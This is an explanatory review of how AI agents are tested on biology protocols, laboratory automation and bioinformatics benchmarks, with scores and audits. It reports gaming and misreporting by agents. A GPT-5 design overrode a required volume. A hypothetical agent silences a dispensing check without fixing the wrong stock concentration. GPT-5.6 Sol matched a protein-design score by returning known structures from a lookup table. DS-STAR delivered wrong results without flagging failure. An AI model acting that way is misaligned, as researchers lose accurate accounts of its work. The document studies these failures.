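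When a model wrote a whole protocol, the benchmark counted a reference step as present if some generated step had a similarity score of at least 0.7 to it. "Add 2.5 µL of primer" and "Add 0.25 µL of primer" are nearly the same sentence, so such a score would probably accept a tenfold error.

Later benchmarks are harder to pass by copying. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) criticises earlier tests for asking models mostly to restate a protocol, and adds up to four irrelevant actions to some of its tasks. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) based *BenchBench-Protocol* on real changes that scientists had made. They work at Benchling, which makes laboratory software for biologists, and compared published protocols with the versions that its users had adapted for their own experiments. They turned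 the differences into 149 questions. Answers earn points for dealing with the effects of a change on later steps.

Claude Opus 5 earned 59% of the points, and eight other models earned between 34% and 47%. Always picking the best of ten answers from Opus 5 would raise its score to about 75%, but a scientist who could recognise the best answer would need the model less. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks, so the scores may understate performance on routine changes. No human experts took the test, so it is unclear what a good score would be. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested, graded the answers, though a second grader gave similar scores.

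*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from requests that users sent to a scientific agent, describes the trade-off in both projects, which are more realistic but lack a clean answer key. The questions in BenchBench-Protocol reward answers that match the change a scientist made, but a different change might have worked as well or better.

### Biomni's cloning protocols under blind review

Biomni, one of the agents in the virus-retrieval test, can also write protocols for cloning, in which a researcher inserts a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same cloning tasks to Biomni, to Claude 3.7 without specialised tools, to a trainee with a master's degree and to a geneticist with more than five years of cloning experience. Each had to produce a full protocol and a map of the finished plasmid. Reviewers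 scored the results from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness without knowing who or what had written them.

Huang and colleagues report that Biomni matched the senior geneticist in a fraction of the time, while the trainee's protocols were often incomplete. However, the paper's results section describes ten tasks and several reviewers, while its methods section describes twenty tasks and one evaluator. The text gives no scores. The circulating score of around 4.5 out of 5 over ten tests comes from an interview with a co-author in the news article *A Research Agent for All Biology*, which also names a different Claude model as the comparison.

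An average rating can hide a protocol that would fail in the laboratory. Ten protocols average 4.5 if five score 5 and five score 4, but also if eight score 5, one scores 4 and one scores 1. Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring a colleague or marking down a machine, but it does not help them find errors that are hard to see on the page. For example, a single wrong letter in a DNA sequence can spoil a cloning plan, and a reviewer would find it only by checking the sequence against the plasmid.

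Huang and colleagues also tested one protocol in the laboratory. A scientist asked Biomni how to insert a guide sequence for the human gene *B2M* into a standard gene-editing plasmid and followed its instructions exactly. Bacterial colonies grew by the next day. The scientist sequenced two of them, and both contained the intended insert.

Sequencing is much stronger evidence than a rating because it reads the DNA that the procedure produced. But this was one trial of a routine technique, and an agent whose protocols failed half the time would have had an even chance of passing it. Cloning can also succeed despite some mistakes, since a researcher needs only one correct colony, so the success does not confirm every quantity in the protocol. Huang and colleagues write that Biomni still struggles with novel experimental reasoning.

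### GPT-5 and 480 plates of protein reactions

The largest laboratory trial is OpenAI and Ginkgo's project on making protein without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA, salts and an energy source to make the protein that the DNA encodes. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 chose the recipes over six rounds. Ginkgo's robots mixed them in 384-well plates and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each well produced. A plate held four copies each of 78 recipes, plus protein standards and positive and negative controls. In six months, the robots ran 480 plates with 29,527 recipes.

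Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, and GPT-5 filled in a structured description of each plate. Before a run, deterministic software checked the layout, the controls, the number of replicates, the permitted volumes and whether each reagent was in stock. Some designs failed these checks, so the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as needed. The paper's main text does not give the number of rejected designs.

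Two of the 480 plates the robots ran had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells received more than the intended 20 µL. The team then added a check for this. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The wells contained glucose and ribose but none of the building blocks of RNA, and made no protein.

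Smith and colleagues cite the two plates as evidence that hallucinations were rare, at less than 1% of executed designs. That figure excludes every design the software rejected, so it describes GPT-5 and the checks together. It also counts only the flaws that someone noticed. A plate without any protein is easy to notice, but a smaller mistake could look like a poor recipe. In the first round, copies of the same recipe sometimes differed by more than 40%. Even after improvements, the typical variation was 17%, enough to hide a modest error in one ingredient.

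OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) described the project as an AI-driven autonomous laboratory, though people still did a great deal of the work. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the reagents, monitored the runs, and tested by hand which solutions formed solids or dispensed badly. They diluted some stocks so that the robot could measure them more accurately. They also bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved both the DNA and the bacterial extract. Both improvements came in the same round as internet access for GPT-5 and a rival group's new paper, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the jump in performance that followed.

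The main result is a protein cost of $422 per gram, 40% below the rival group's $698, with a 27% higher yield. The rival group's figures are its published ones, while staff measured the new recipes by hand in small tubes, where yields were far higher than in the plates. Based on the published costs, the new mixture is about $390 cheaper per litre, but only about $65 of that comes from GPT-5's choice of reagents. The rest comes from using less extract and DNA, which the standard workflow added to every well in fixed amounts. GPT-5 still had to find recipes that gave a high yield with less of both.

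In the first three rounds, a second language model, prompted to act as a principal investigator, scored the designs before the team chose which to run. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without any scoring. These findings offer weak support for using a model's scores to predict laboratory results.

The team also tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins. Six yielded enough to be visible on a gel, a standard laboratory test, and a different assay detected nine. A recipe tuned on one protein may therefore need more tuning for another. The two companies paid for the study, and all the authors are current or former employees, but the yields are physical measurements that another laboratory could repeat.

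### A tenfold dilution error

Ginkgo's conversion error was conspicuous because it was so large. A smaller one may be visible or silent depending on the size of the batch. Suppose an agent writes code to prepare a PCR mix in which a primer, a short strand of DNA that marks where copying starts, should have a concentration of 0.5 µM. The volume of stock to add is

target concentration × final volume / stock concentration.

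The tube in the freezer contains primer at 10 µM, but the code is written for 100 µM, another common concentration. The robot's software blocks volumes below 1 µL because the robot cannot dispense them accurately.

| | 50 µL batch | 500 µL batch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct volume of stock | 2.5 µL | 25 µL |
| Volume in the code | 0.25 µL | 2.5 µL |
| Minimum-volume check | Stops the run | Passes |
| Primer concentration if the robot runs the code | 0.05 µM | 0.05 µM |

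Both columns contain the same mistake, which would make both mixes ten times too dilute. The check catches the error in the small batch only because the wrong volume happens to fall below 1 µL.

A self-debugging loop could undo even that protection by removing the error message without correcting the assumption about the stock. After the message about 0.25 µL, the agent might prepare 500 µL instead, which would pass. It might dilute the stock tenfold and dispense 2.5 µL, which is a sensible remedy for small volumes but would still give a final concentration of 0.05 µM. Or it might raise the dispensed volume to the permitted minimum of 1 µL, which would give 0.2 µM.

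With so little primer, the PCR may produce a faint signal or none. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the samples contain little target DNA.

### Checks that suit laboratory work

Different checks catch different mistakes. The last column applies each one to the 500 µL batch.

| Check | What it can catch | Does it catch the dilution error? |
|---|---|---|
| Units attached to every number | Nanolitres read as microlitres | No, both concentrations are in µM |
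| Limits on volumes | Amounts too small to dispense, overfull wells | No, 2.5 µL is an ordinary volume |
| Stock concentration taken from the inventory | A script that assumes the wrong stock | Yes, if the inventory is right |
| Dry run without liquid | Collisions, a missing tip rack, a misplaced plate | No |
| Run with dyed water | Missed or partial transfers | Only if someone calculates the expected colour from the intended 20-fold dilution |
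| No-template control | Contamination | No, it stays blank as it should |
| Positive control made with the robot's mix | A reaction that does not work | Probably, because a sample known to contain the DNA gives a weak signal |

Having the script look up the concentration by the tube's barcode takes little effort and addresses the cause of the problem, because the agent no longer has to assume a value. The inventory record can still be wrong, so the positive control remains necessary.

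Software can also check rules specific to an experiment. Setty and colleagues wrote 22 such rules, such as using a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the no-template control, and had a language model compare each script with the list. On 24 scripts, the rules and model together reached an F1 of 0.97, after the researchers corrected the labels of the two faulty tutorials. Either one alone did worse. Setty and colleagues describe this as a test of rule coverage because each planted error broke one of the listed rules. The score does not show how well the method finds errors that the rules don't cover.

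The researchers also pointed a camera at the pipette to catch failures during the run. In five trials of each kind, the system detected a missing tip every time. It detected a partial transfer of red or yellow liquid in three of five trials by default, and in all five when a vision model inspected every well. With clear water, it detected no partial transfers by default and one when the model inspected every well. Laboratories that rely on a camera should therefore rehearse with dye, though clear liquids will remain hard to monitor in the real experiment.

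Unlike the other checks, a small pilot uses the real reagents and measures the real result. For the PCR mix, a few wells with known DNA would reveal the weak signal before the robot used up the samples. Whether a pilot is worth the delay depends on what would be lost if the experiment failed. Ginkgo's reactions usually took 20 hours to incubate, so a pilot before each of 480 plates would have added far more time than the two flawed plates wasted. A day's delay is worthwhile when the experiment would use a patient's only tissue sample.

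## Benchmarks with known answers, altered inputs and repeated runs

A benchmark tests an agent's data analysis on tasks for which the graders already have answers. The best scores on benchmarks for biomedical agents range from about 25% to 100%, partly because the tasks differ in difficulty and partly because graders measure different things.

### What graders count

Graders can count the steps an agent completes, compare its final answer with ground truth, or compare several runs of the same task. Suppose an agent has to find the genes that differ between two groups of mice, and the correct list contains 100 genes. The agent runs the analysis twice, completing all five steps and returning 100 genes each time. Each list contains 50 correct genes, and the two lists share 90 genes.

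Suppose an agent completes both of its two runs, for a completion rate of 100%. Each run lists 100 genes, 50 of which are on the correct list of 100, and the two runs share 90 genes. Many graders compare lists with the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Each run scores 50/150, or 0.33, against the correct list, but the two runs score 90/110, or 0.82, against each other. The completion rate and the agreement between runs don't show that half the genes in each run are wrong.

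### Ten pipelines with a lenient grader

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) gave agents ten complete analyses to run. In one, the agent had to find the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family with three affected siblings. In others, it had to identify viruses in a dolphin's faeces, compare gene activity in three mouse models of Alzheimer's disease, or count RNA molecules in simulated data. Each task came with a goal, the input files and the columns required in the final table.

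To limit the computing needed, Fa and colleagues chose analyses that finish within four hours on a machine with 48 GB of memory, which favours small organisms and tidy data. Several datasets come from public tutorials, so some models' training data may have included worked solutions. The agents also had internet access, and some may have found solutions online.

GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 100% for completing the required steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each above 90%. It received the agent's final table, the reference table and a list of the folders and files the agent had created. It was instructed to prioritize completion of the pipeline over correctness of the results and to disregard invented values, though it had little besides file names and the final table from which to identify them. A score of 100% therefore means that the expected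 files existed and that the agent had produced a final table. The judge recorded separately whether that table matched the reference, and the headline scores do not include this.

The rule was lenient because only four of the ten tasks have outputs that a grader can mark right or wrong. In the other six, competent analysts could choose different methods and reach different results.

The completion rate also depends on the harness, as a few of the published results show:

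| Model | Codex CLI | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 96% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6% | Not reported | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.5% | Not reported | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.5% | Not reported | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0% | Not reported | 62.9% |

Qwen3-Coder completed nothing in one harness and most of the work in another, so its score in either is weak evidence about the model alone. These models all date from 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, and newer ones would probably complete more. Fa and colleagues also noticed that some of the weaker models got stuck in repeated error correction or gave up early, while the strongest models recovered and finished.

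### Four runs of the same analysis

Fa and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 do each task four times, except for one human genome analysis that was too expensive to repeat. They used the Jaccard index to measure how much the final results overlapped between runs. Where the results included numbers, they calculated the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the numbers from two runs lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

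The reported averages are 0.43 for overlap and 0.73 for correlation. The nine published overlap values actually average 0.48. The lower figure is what one gets by dividing their sum by ten, as if the task without repeats had scored zero. The correction matters less than the spread between tasks:

| Task | Overlap of results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation behind cystic fibrosis | 1.00 | Not applicable |
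| RNA counts in simulated data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gene activity in a yeast | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Viruses in a dolphin sample | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Microbes with and without added nutrients | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Pathways in Alzheimer's mouse models | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Cell types and genes after exercise | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Gene clusters shared by four bacteria | 0.004 | Not applicable |
| Mutations in evolved *E. coli* | 0.00 | Not applicable |

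GPT-5.2 was stable when a task had one definite answer, such as a single mutation, and mostly unstable when it had to make many choices. The pathway task is a routine gene-set analysis. A researcher who ran it once would have received one of four lists with little in common, even though the agent usually completes the pipeline. The correlation of 0.22 overstates the agreement between runs, because it covers only pathways that all four reported.

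Some of the disagreement is about wording. The index compares free-text descriptions for the bacterial gene clusters, and cell-type labels along with gene names for the exercise study. If one run reported "satellite cells" and another called the same cells "muscle stem cells", the index would show no overlap. The *E. coli* task compares exact genome positions, so the disagreement there may be real, although runs that used different reference sequences would also number the positions differently.

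Different settings do not always produce different results. In the RNA counting task, two of the four runs used basic settings, one kept duplicate sequences when it built its index, and one corrected for known sequencing biases, yet the counts agreed almost perfectly. Fa and colleagues expect agents to become more stable when researchers fix the tool versions, settings and reference data in advance. Stable results can still be wrong, as GPT-5.5's repeated wrong counts in VirBench showed.

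### Damaged files, decoys and padded prompts

Real data often arrive damaged or mislabelled. To imitate this, Fa and colleagues altered each task in three ways: they corrupted an input file, added a decoy file that the agent should ignore, or put hundreds of words of irrelevant background before the prompt. They then read the execution traces to see how the agent reacted.

The agent noticed the corruption in seven of the ten tasks, but in at least four of them it carried on. In the *E. coli*, human genome and microbe comparison tasks, it flagged the problem and then worked around it with another analysis or a downloaded reference. In the RNA counting task, it identified the bad input but kept going until a later tool failed. It stopped early in the yeast task, where the sequence file was unusable. In the exercise study, it identified the corrupted data and stopped, as Fa and colleagues wanted.

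An agent that finds a damaged input file can sometimes reasonably continue. If the file is a public reference genome, a careful analyst would download a fresh copy and say so in the report. But a patient's sample has no public replacement, and an analysis that works around it is no longer an analysis of that patient. If the agent mentions the damage only in the log, people who read just the final table won't know about it.

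In the other three tasks, the agent did not detect the corruption. In the cystic fibrosis task, Fa and colleagues had scrambled the family records so that they contradicted the prompt, and the agent completed the analysis but got a wrong result. In the Alzheimer's task, it accepted gene statistics with an obviously implausible distribution. In the bacterial task, it used whatever sequences it found without checking them.

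Fa and colleagues acknowledge that some of their corruptions made files unreadable, which would have stopped the program even if the agent didn't understand the problem. The seven detections therefore partly reflect how badly the files were damaged.

The agent used a decoy in two tasks. In the bacteria task, its script selected every file with a certain extension, including the genome of an organism that did not belong in the study. In the microbe task, it searched a virus database instead of the required bacterial one.

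The padded prompts contained 808 to 1,877 extra words on the right subject. The paper reports that agents completed 28% fewer steps as a result, a figure that is the average change in percentage points. Three tasks fell from fully completed to no steps completed, because the agent kept restating the assignment and then stopped. Three others fell by 12.5 to 20 points, three did not change, and the *E. coli* task rose by 75 points. A researcher would at least notice the three complete failures, because they produced no result.

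The padded run probably scored 75 points higher by chance, not because of the irrelevant text. For a gain that large, the unaltered run must have completed at most a quarter of its steps. The main weakness of the experiment is that Fa and colleagues ran each altered task once, so they cannot separate the effect of the alteration from ordinary variation between runs. Even if the ten tasks were a random sample of bioinformatics tasks, seven detections out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%, and two decoy failures with a rate from 3% to 56%. The traces are good evidence that agents sometimes notice bad data and continue, but not of how often they do so.

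### BixBench and its faulty answers

BixBench tests whether an agent can answer specific questions about real datasets, such as how many genes pass a threshold. It has 205 questions from more than 50 analyses. According to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), a model judge compares the agent's free-form answer with an expert's reference solution and marks it right or wrong. In a multiple-choice version, a second model reads the agent's notebook and answer and picks an option.

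In the original 2025 paper, agents answered about 21% of the questions correctly. By February 2026, the best agent, Biomni Lab, had reached 52.2%, according to *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) by Phylo, which sells the agent. Phylo found the remaining failures hard to reconcile with its users' experience, so it examined the questions the agents had missed.

Some failures were the agents' own errors, such as mixing up genes whose activity had risen with genes whose activity had fallen. Others came from ambiguous questions, such as one that did not specify whether "benign" variants included "likely benign" ones. In other cases the reference answer was wrong. Some reference analyses had run DESeq2, which expects raw gene counts, on already normalised data, so an agent would gain the point only by repeating the mistake.

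Phylo and several domain experts removed or corrected the faulty questions in a sample and kept 50, known as BixBench-Verified-50. The same agents did much better on it:

| Agent, February 2026 | All 205 questions | 50 verified questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% |

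The verified scores are a better guide to what these agents could do, because experts had checked the answers. They may be somewhat too high, however, because Phylo looked for faults after agents had failed and would have been less likely to notice a faulty question that an agent happened to answer as expected. Each question is worth two percentage points. K-Dense, another vendor, has since reported 45 correct answers out of 50 for its own agent, only about half a question more than Biomni Lab's average.

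In its *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (September 2026), the DeepAutonomy team claimed 169 correct answers out of 205 (82.4%) on the full set, the highest recent figure. This is hard to reconcile with Phylo's finding that many reference answers were faulty, since an agent would have to reproduce some of the faults to score so well. DeepAutonomy also audited the benchmark, and warns that an analysis is not necessarily wrong when its answer differs from the reference.

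The report's scores for competing systems come from those systems' own publications. It lists an agent based on GPT-5.2 at roughly 70%, while Phylo measured 38.5% for the same model in a different harness. The gap of about 30 points could come from the harness, the grading or both. Until an independent group runs these systems under the same conditions, the 82.4% is best treated as a developer's claim. The February scores on verified questions are older but were graded against a more reliable answer key.

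The September system answered about 71% of questions correctly in each of two areas, pathway analysis and differential gene activity, which together account for 21 of its 36 mistakes. The DeepAutonomy team explains that these questions involve a series of decisions about samples, models, filters and gene identifiers, so an early error carries through to the answer.

### Whole studies from raw data

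*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole studies instead of single questions. For each of 20 published papers, agents received the raw data, the research objective and a description of the methods. They had to produce 138 result files in all, such as tables of read counts, gene differences and enriched pathways. A program compared each file with the published one and passed it if the similarity score was at least 0.80, a threshold experts had judged sufficient to preserve the main biological interpretation.

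The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%. Kimi K3 scored 47%, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 46%. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it put some files in the wrong format, which is inconvenient for a researcher but not a scientific error. Attempts took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average.

The average score was 10% on studies with more than 100 GB of raw data and 37% on those with less than 50 GB. The pass rate was 30% for files one step from the raw data, 44% for those two steps away, and 24% for results three or more steps away. Accumulating errors alone would not produce this pattern, because the first step would then have the highest pass rate. Some kinds of file are probably harder to reproduce than others, whichever step they come from.

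A model judge also labelled what went wrong in each attempt. Repetitive retry loops were 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts as in all attempts, and the highest-scoring quarter had none. This fits the earlier finding on programming puzzles that further repairs rarely help once an agent is stuck in a loop. Placeholder or invented outputs were also more common in the lowest-scoring quarter. Badly chosen settings were less common in that quarter, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before it can misconfigure a method. Bad settings may therefore make up a larger share of errors as agents get better at finishing.

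The BixBench3 prompts named the tools, settings and comparisons, because a valid alternative method would have produced a different file and been marked wrong. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent carries out somebody else's plan. It also treats the published results as correct, so an agent loses points if it avoids an error the original researchers made.

### Problems solved once in five attempts

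Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes another approach to avoiding subjective answers. The benchmark's 99 questions are about facts that the data's creators controlled or confirmed separately. An agent may have to identify which gene the experimenters switched off, or which virus infected a patient whose diagnosis a laboratory test had confirmed. It can use any method and is graded only on its final answer. Each question's author also had to show that the data contained the signal needed to answer it.

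Up to five experts tried each question. Seventy-six questions were solved by at least one expert, and the other 23 were solved by none. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the first group and 23.5% on the second. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest on the second group, at 30%.

Each model tried every question five times, so its successes can be sorted by how often it repeated them:

| Model and questions | Solved in 4 or 5 attempts | Solved in only 1 or 2 attempts |
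|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, solved by experts | 86% | 9% |
| Opus 4.6, not solved by experts | 44% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6, solved by experts | 75% | 9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, not solved by experts | 22% | 56% |

The percentages are shares of the questions that the model solved at least once. For Opus 4.6 on the harder group, that works out to nine questions, of which it solved four reliably and four in only one or two attempts. These numbers are small, but the same shift appears in both models. Mythos Preview wrote this analysis itself, and Anthropic's staff thought it was sound.

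If only one of five attempts is correct, a researcher without an answer key cannot tell which one it is. Taking a majority vote helps only when the agent is fairly reliable. If each independent run has a 90% chance of being right, at least three of five runs will be right 99% of the time. This falls to 32% when each run has a 40% chance, and to 6% when each has a 20% chance. If the wrong runs agree and outnumber the correct ones, the vote will select the wrong answer.

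Anthropic observed that Opus 4.6, when unsure, often tried several methods and chose the answer they converged on. This should work better than repeating one method, because different methods are less likely to fail in the same way. But they can all give wrong answers if they share an input error, such as a mislabelled file.

Anthropic also concludes that Claude outperforms panels of five experts on some tasks. Questions were classed as harder because the experts failed them, so any correct answer would beat the panel. At least one expert solved each of the other 76 questions, while Opus 4.6 failed in more than a fifth of its attempts at them. The results support the narrower but still impressive claim that Claude can sometimes answer questions that several specialists could not.

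### Pathogen surveillance and single-cell data

*BioSecBench-Surveillance* contains 100 tasks on pathogen genomes, such as identifying a variant in wastewater or finding genes for antibiotic resistance. The agents received the data and context but no instructions on method. Ordinary software rather than a model graded their answers, using a tolerance set for each number. The researchers ran each of 16 combinations of model and harness three times on every task.

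Claude Opus 4.8 in the PI harness and GPT-5.5 in Codex tied for first place, each with 50.2% of gradable attempts correct. Gradable attempts exclude refusals, which are often a concern when tasks involve dangerous pathogens. Counting refusals as failures, GPT-5.5 answered 47% of all attempts correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 40%. The harness also affected accuracy. Opus 4.8 got 50% of gradable attempts correct in PI but 39% in Claude Code.

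Agents nearly always chose suitable tools, but they made mistakes with the reference sequence, threshold, filter or method of adjusting for differences between samples.

Agents scored lowest, averaging 20%, on detecting anomalies, where they had to flag something unexpected without being told what to look for. They often ran the right analysis, found a small amount of a dangerous organism and dismissed it as background. This is a serious mistake in surveillance, which is partly meant to find such organisms early.

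*Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025), later published in *Genome Biology*, tests agents on 50 tasks across several species, programming languages and measurement technologies. Its 18 metrics fall into four groups: how well the agent constructs a program, how efficiently it works, how it uses bioinformatics knowledge and how good the completed task is. The researchers also examine consistency between runs and the causes of failure. A single average over these metrics would mix speed with correctness, so anyone choosing an agent for research should look at the scores for the completed task separately.

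Harder tests of single-cell work followed in 2026. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* presents 21 problems in which agents must recover a scientific conclusion from raw or nearly raw data, without prescribed methods. One problem concerns immune cells that react to melanoma. Diks (2026) reports in *scBench-Long* that the best combination of model and harness passed 16 of 63 runs (25.4%).

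If the 63 runs are three attempts at each problem, 16 passes (25.4%) could mean that the agent solved five problems every time and a sixth once, or that it solved 16 problems once each. An agent with the first pattern would be useful on certain kinds of problem, but one with the second would not be reliable on any. The best score in BixBench3 was almost twice as high as 25.4%, possibly because its prompts specify the methods, although the tasks and grading also differ.

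### High scores by the wrong route

A correct answer does not prove that the agent did the analysis. BioSecBench-Surveillance reports that a file name, a sequence header or a stray database number was often enough for an agent to name the organism and give the expected answer without analysing the data. Its developers had to remove every such clue. Other benchmarks that reuse published data have the same weakness if a model can recognise the study.

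In *ReproBAIT* (2026), Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio asked coding agents to rebuild published biology tools from a paper and training data. One of the tools, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein structures. The score for this tool was based on how many of the generated structures were "designable", which roughly means that a suitable protein sequence should fold into the same shape.

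GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original tool, averaging about 100% of its score, but it had not trained a generator. Its program returned known structures from a lookup table, and 86–98% of its outputs were nearly identical to entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. Natural proteins fold, so they pass a test of whether a structure can fold. The score was accurate, but the program could not invent a protein. Muthupandiyan and colleagues discovered the copying by comparing the outputs with known structures, a check that was not part of the score.

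Phylo's BiomniBench scores an agent's execution trace on how the agent handled data, chose methods, applied statistics, used sources and reasoned. On the first 15 tasks, Biomni Lab scored 65.0, senior pharmaceutical scientists 68.5 and junior scientists 48.5. These results are preliminary and come from the company that makes Biomni Lab. Scoring the trace would penalise a lookup table that a score based on the final answer rewards. It would also give credit to an agent that made a sound choice different from the reference.

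### Questions without an answer key

Benchmark designers have to leave out much of what researchers do because they need answers that a grader can defend. BioSecBench-Surveillance includes only tasks with one objective answer, though its developers acknowledge that real surveillance often depends on judgement. Anthropic cannot tell whether the questions that neither people nor models have solved are impossible or just very hard.

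A good score is therefore evidence of competence on clear questions with known answers. It can justify using an agent for similar work, such as counting RNA molecules with a standard tool, especially if repeated runs agree, but it gives much weaker support to a new finding. If an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark reports that a gene drives a disease, the chance that the claim is true could be far below 90%. The data may be messier than the benchmark's, the question may be vaguer, and few of the candidate genes may drive the disease. Nobody can look up the right gene, but an expert can still check the script for errors such as counting cells as if they were patients.

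## Expert audits of agents' code and conclusions

A benchmark score shows whether an agent reached the expected answer, whereas in an audit, experts read the agent's script, logs and report to look for the step that went wrong. Most audits have covered general data analysis or machine learning, but one detailed study covers patient records from an eye hospital.

### Silent errors among failed runs

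DS-STAR is a general data-science agent that writes a plan, runs code for it, and has a language model verify the plan against the code and its results over several rounds. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined its failures on three benchmarks with 1,054 tasks in total. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it delivered a wrong result that looked normal, without reporting a failure.

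It would be easy to read the 69.8% as the chance that an agent's result is wrong, but it describes only runs that had already failed. The same 405 errors give quite different shares of other totals:

| Compared with | Silent errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that scored zero | 405 of 580 | 69.8% |
| Runs that delivered a result | 405 of 970 | 41.8% |
| All tasks | 405 of 1,054 | 38.4% |

The middle row is closest to a user's position, because a user sees the delivered results without knowing which scored zero. Its figure may still be too low, because the audit left out every result that earned any credit, including partly wrong answers on tasks that give partial credit.

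Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error one main cause. The most common was a wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong rows or source, which affected 17.6% of delivered results. Wrong transformations, in which the agent combines or reshapes tables incorrectly, affected 12.4%. Wrong calculations, wrong outputs, and fabricated or unsupported data together affected about another 12%.

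Agents can merge tables incorrectly without triggering an error message. In one example, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without matching the entries by rank. The program paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other, producing 25 rows instead of five. In another, the agent joined two tables by keeping only the years found in both, which dropped one year.

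DS-STAR has a verifier in addition to a repair loop, yet the verifier accepted these results. This is evidence against relying on a model's approval, but it comes from only one agent running on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yan and colleagues do not say who labelled the errors. They also use the audit to motivate RADAR, their own system for checking an agent's operations as it works, so an independent check of the labels would be useful.

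Very little of this evidence is biomedical. DABStep, one of the three benchmarks, has 450 questions about financial data. DS-STAR answered 32.9% correctly, so DABStep accounts for about 302 of the 580 failures. DA-Code has 500 general data-science tasks, and KramaBench has 104 tasks in six fields, one of which is biomedicine. DS-STAR earned half of the available points on the biomedical tasks, while human experts in an earlier study earned all of them. The audit does not split its error types by field, so the 41.8% can't serve as an error rate for biomedical work. The kinds of error are more likely to apply to biomedical work, since a join that drops a year of sales records could also drop a hospital's patient records.

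### Where models go wrong in biology

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, break errors down by field. They built a benchmark of data-analysis questions in biology, chemistry, physics, geography and environmental science, and tested 15 language models on it. Their error analysis uses synthetic datasets on subjects such as how plants respond to stress, so the biological data are realistic in form but do not come from patients or experiments.

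They classified each wrong answer by its first error: misinterpreting the question (scope), picking the wrong columns (variable), using an unsuitable method or applying a method incorrectly (function), misjudging how variables relate (relationship), or drawing a conclusion that the model's analysis did not support (conclusion).

In biology, function errors were the main problem. Models made them in 29.8% of the questions where such an error was possible, which is how Shi and colleagues calculate the rate for each error type. Typically, a model recognised the relevant biological quantities but used a generic statistical procedure where the subject called for a specialised one.

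A survival study gives a familiar example of this kind of mistake. Suppose half the patients are still alive when the study ends. A model that compares two groups' average survival times with an ordinary t-test uses the right columns and groups, but it treats each living patient's last visit as a death. Survival methods are designed to account for patients who were still alive when last seen.

Biology also had the lowest average accuracy of the five fields, at 39.2% on open-ended questions. Models correctly answered 71.6% of biology questions that asked them to describe the data and 22.5% of those that asked for a prediction. The 39.2% average includes some weak models. Across all fields, the smallest Llama model answered 5% of questions correctly, while GPT-5.4, the best model tested, answered 58.3%.

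The breakdown by model is more useful to a reviewer than the averages. Small models often chose the wrong variables. Stronger models did so less often, and most of their remaining errors concerned the method or the relationships between variables. Checking that a script reads the right file and uses the right columns therefore targets errors that stronger models rarely make.

These models answered each question in a single structured reply. An agent that could run code and inspect the output might correct some of the arithmetic, but more careful execution would not fix a wrong choice of test.

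### An eye hospital's records, analysed 27 times

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) gives the closest look so far at an agent working on real clinical data. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital based their test on a published study of neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. The study followed 7,802 eyes through 118,255 clinic visits while patients received injections to slow the damage. Its data and analysis script were already public, so the researchers could compare the agent's work with the original analysis.

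The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, used between February and July 2026 in three products. Chat is conversational and does not run scripts by itself. Code writes and runs scripts on the user's computer. Cowork has the most freedom and may choose its own programming language. The agent received the data and a description of each column, but not the paper or the original script.

The researchers also varied how much help the agent got. In some runs, it only had to propose research questions. In others, it received three outcomes to study, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the rest, it had to follow a detailed plan it was given. Three products, three levels of help and three repetitions gave 27 runs, 18 of which included a statistical analysis.

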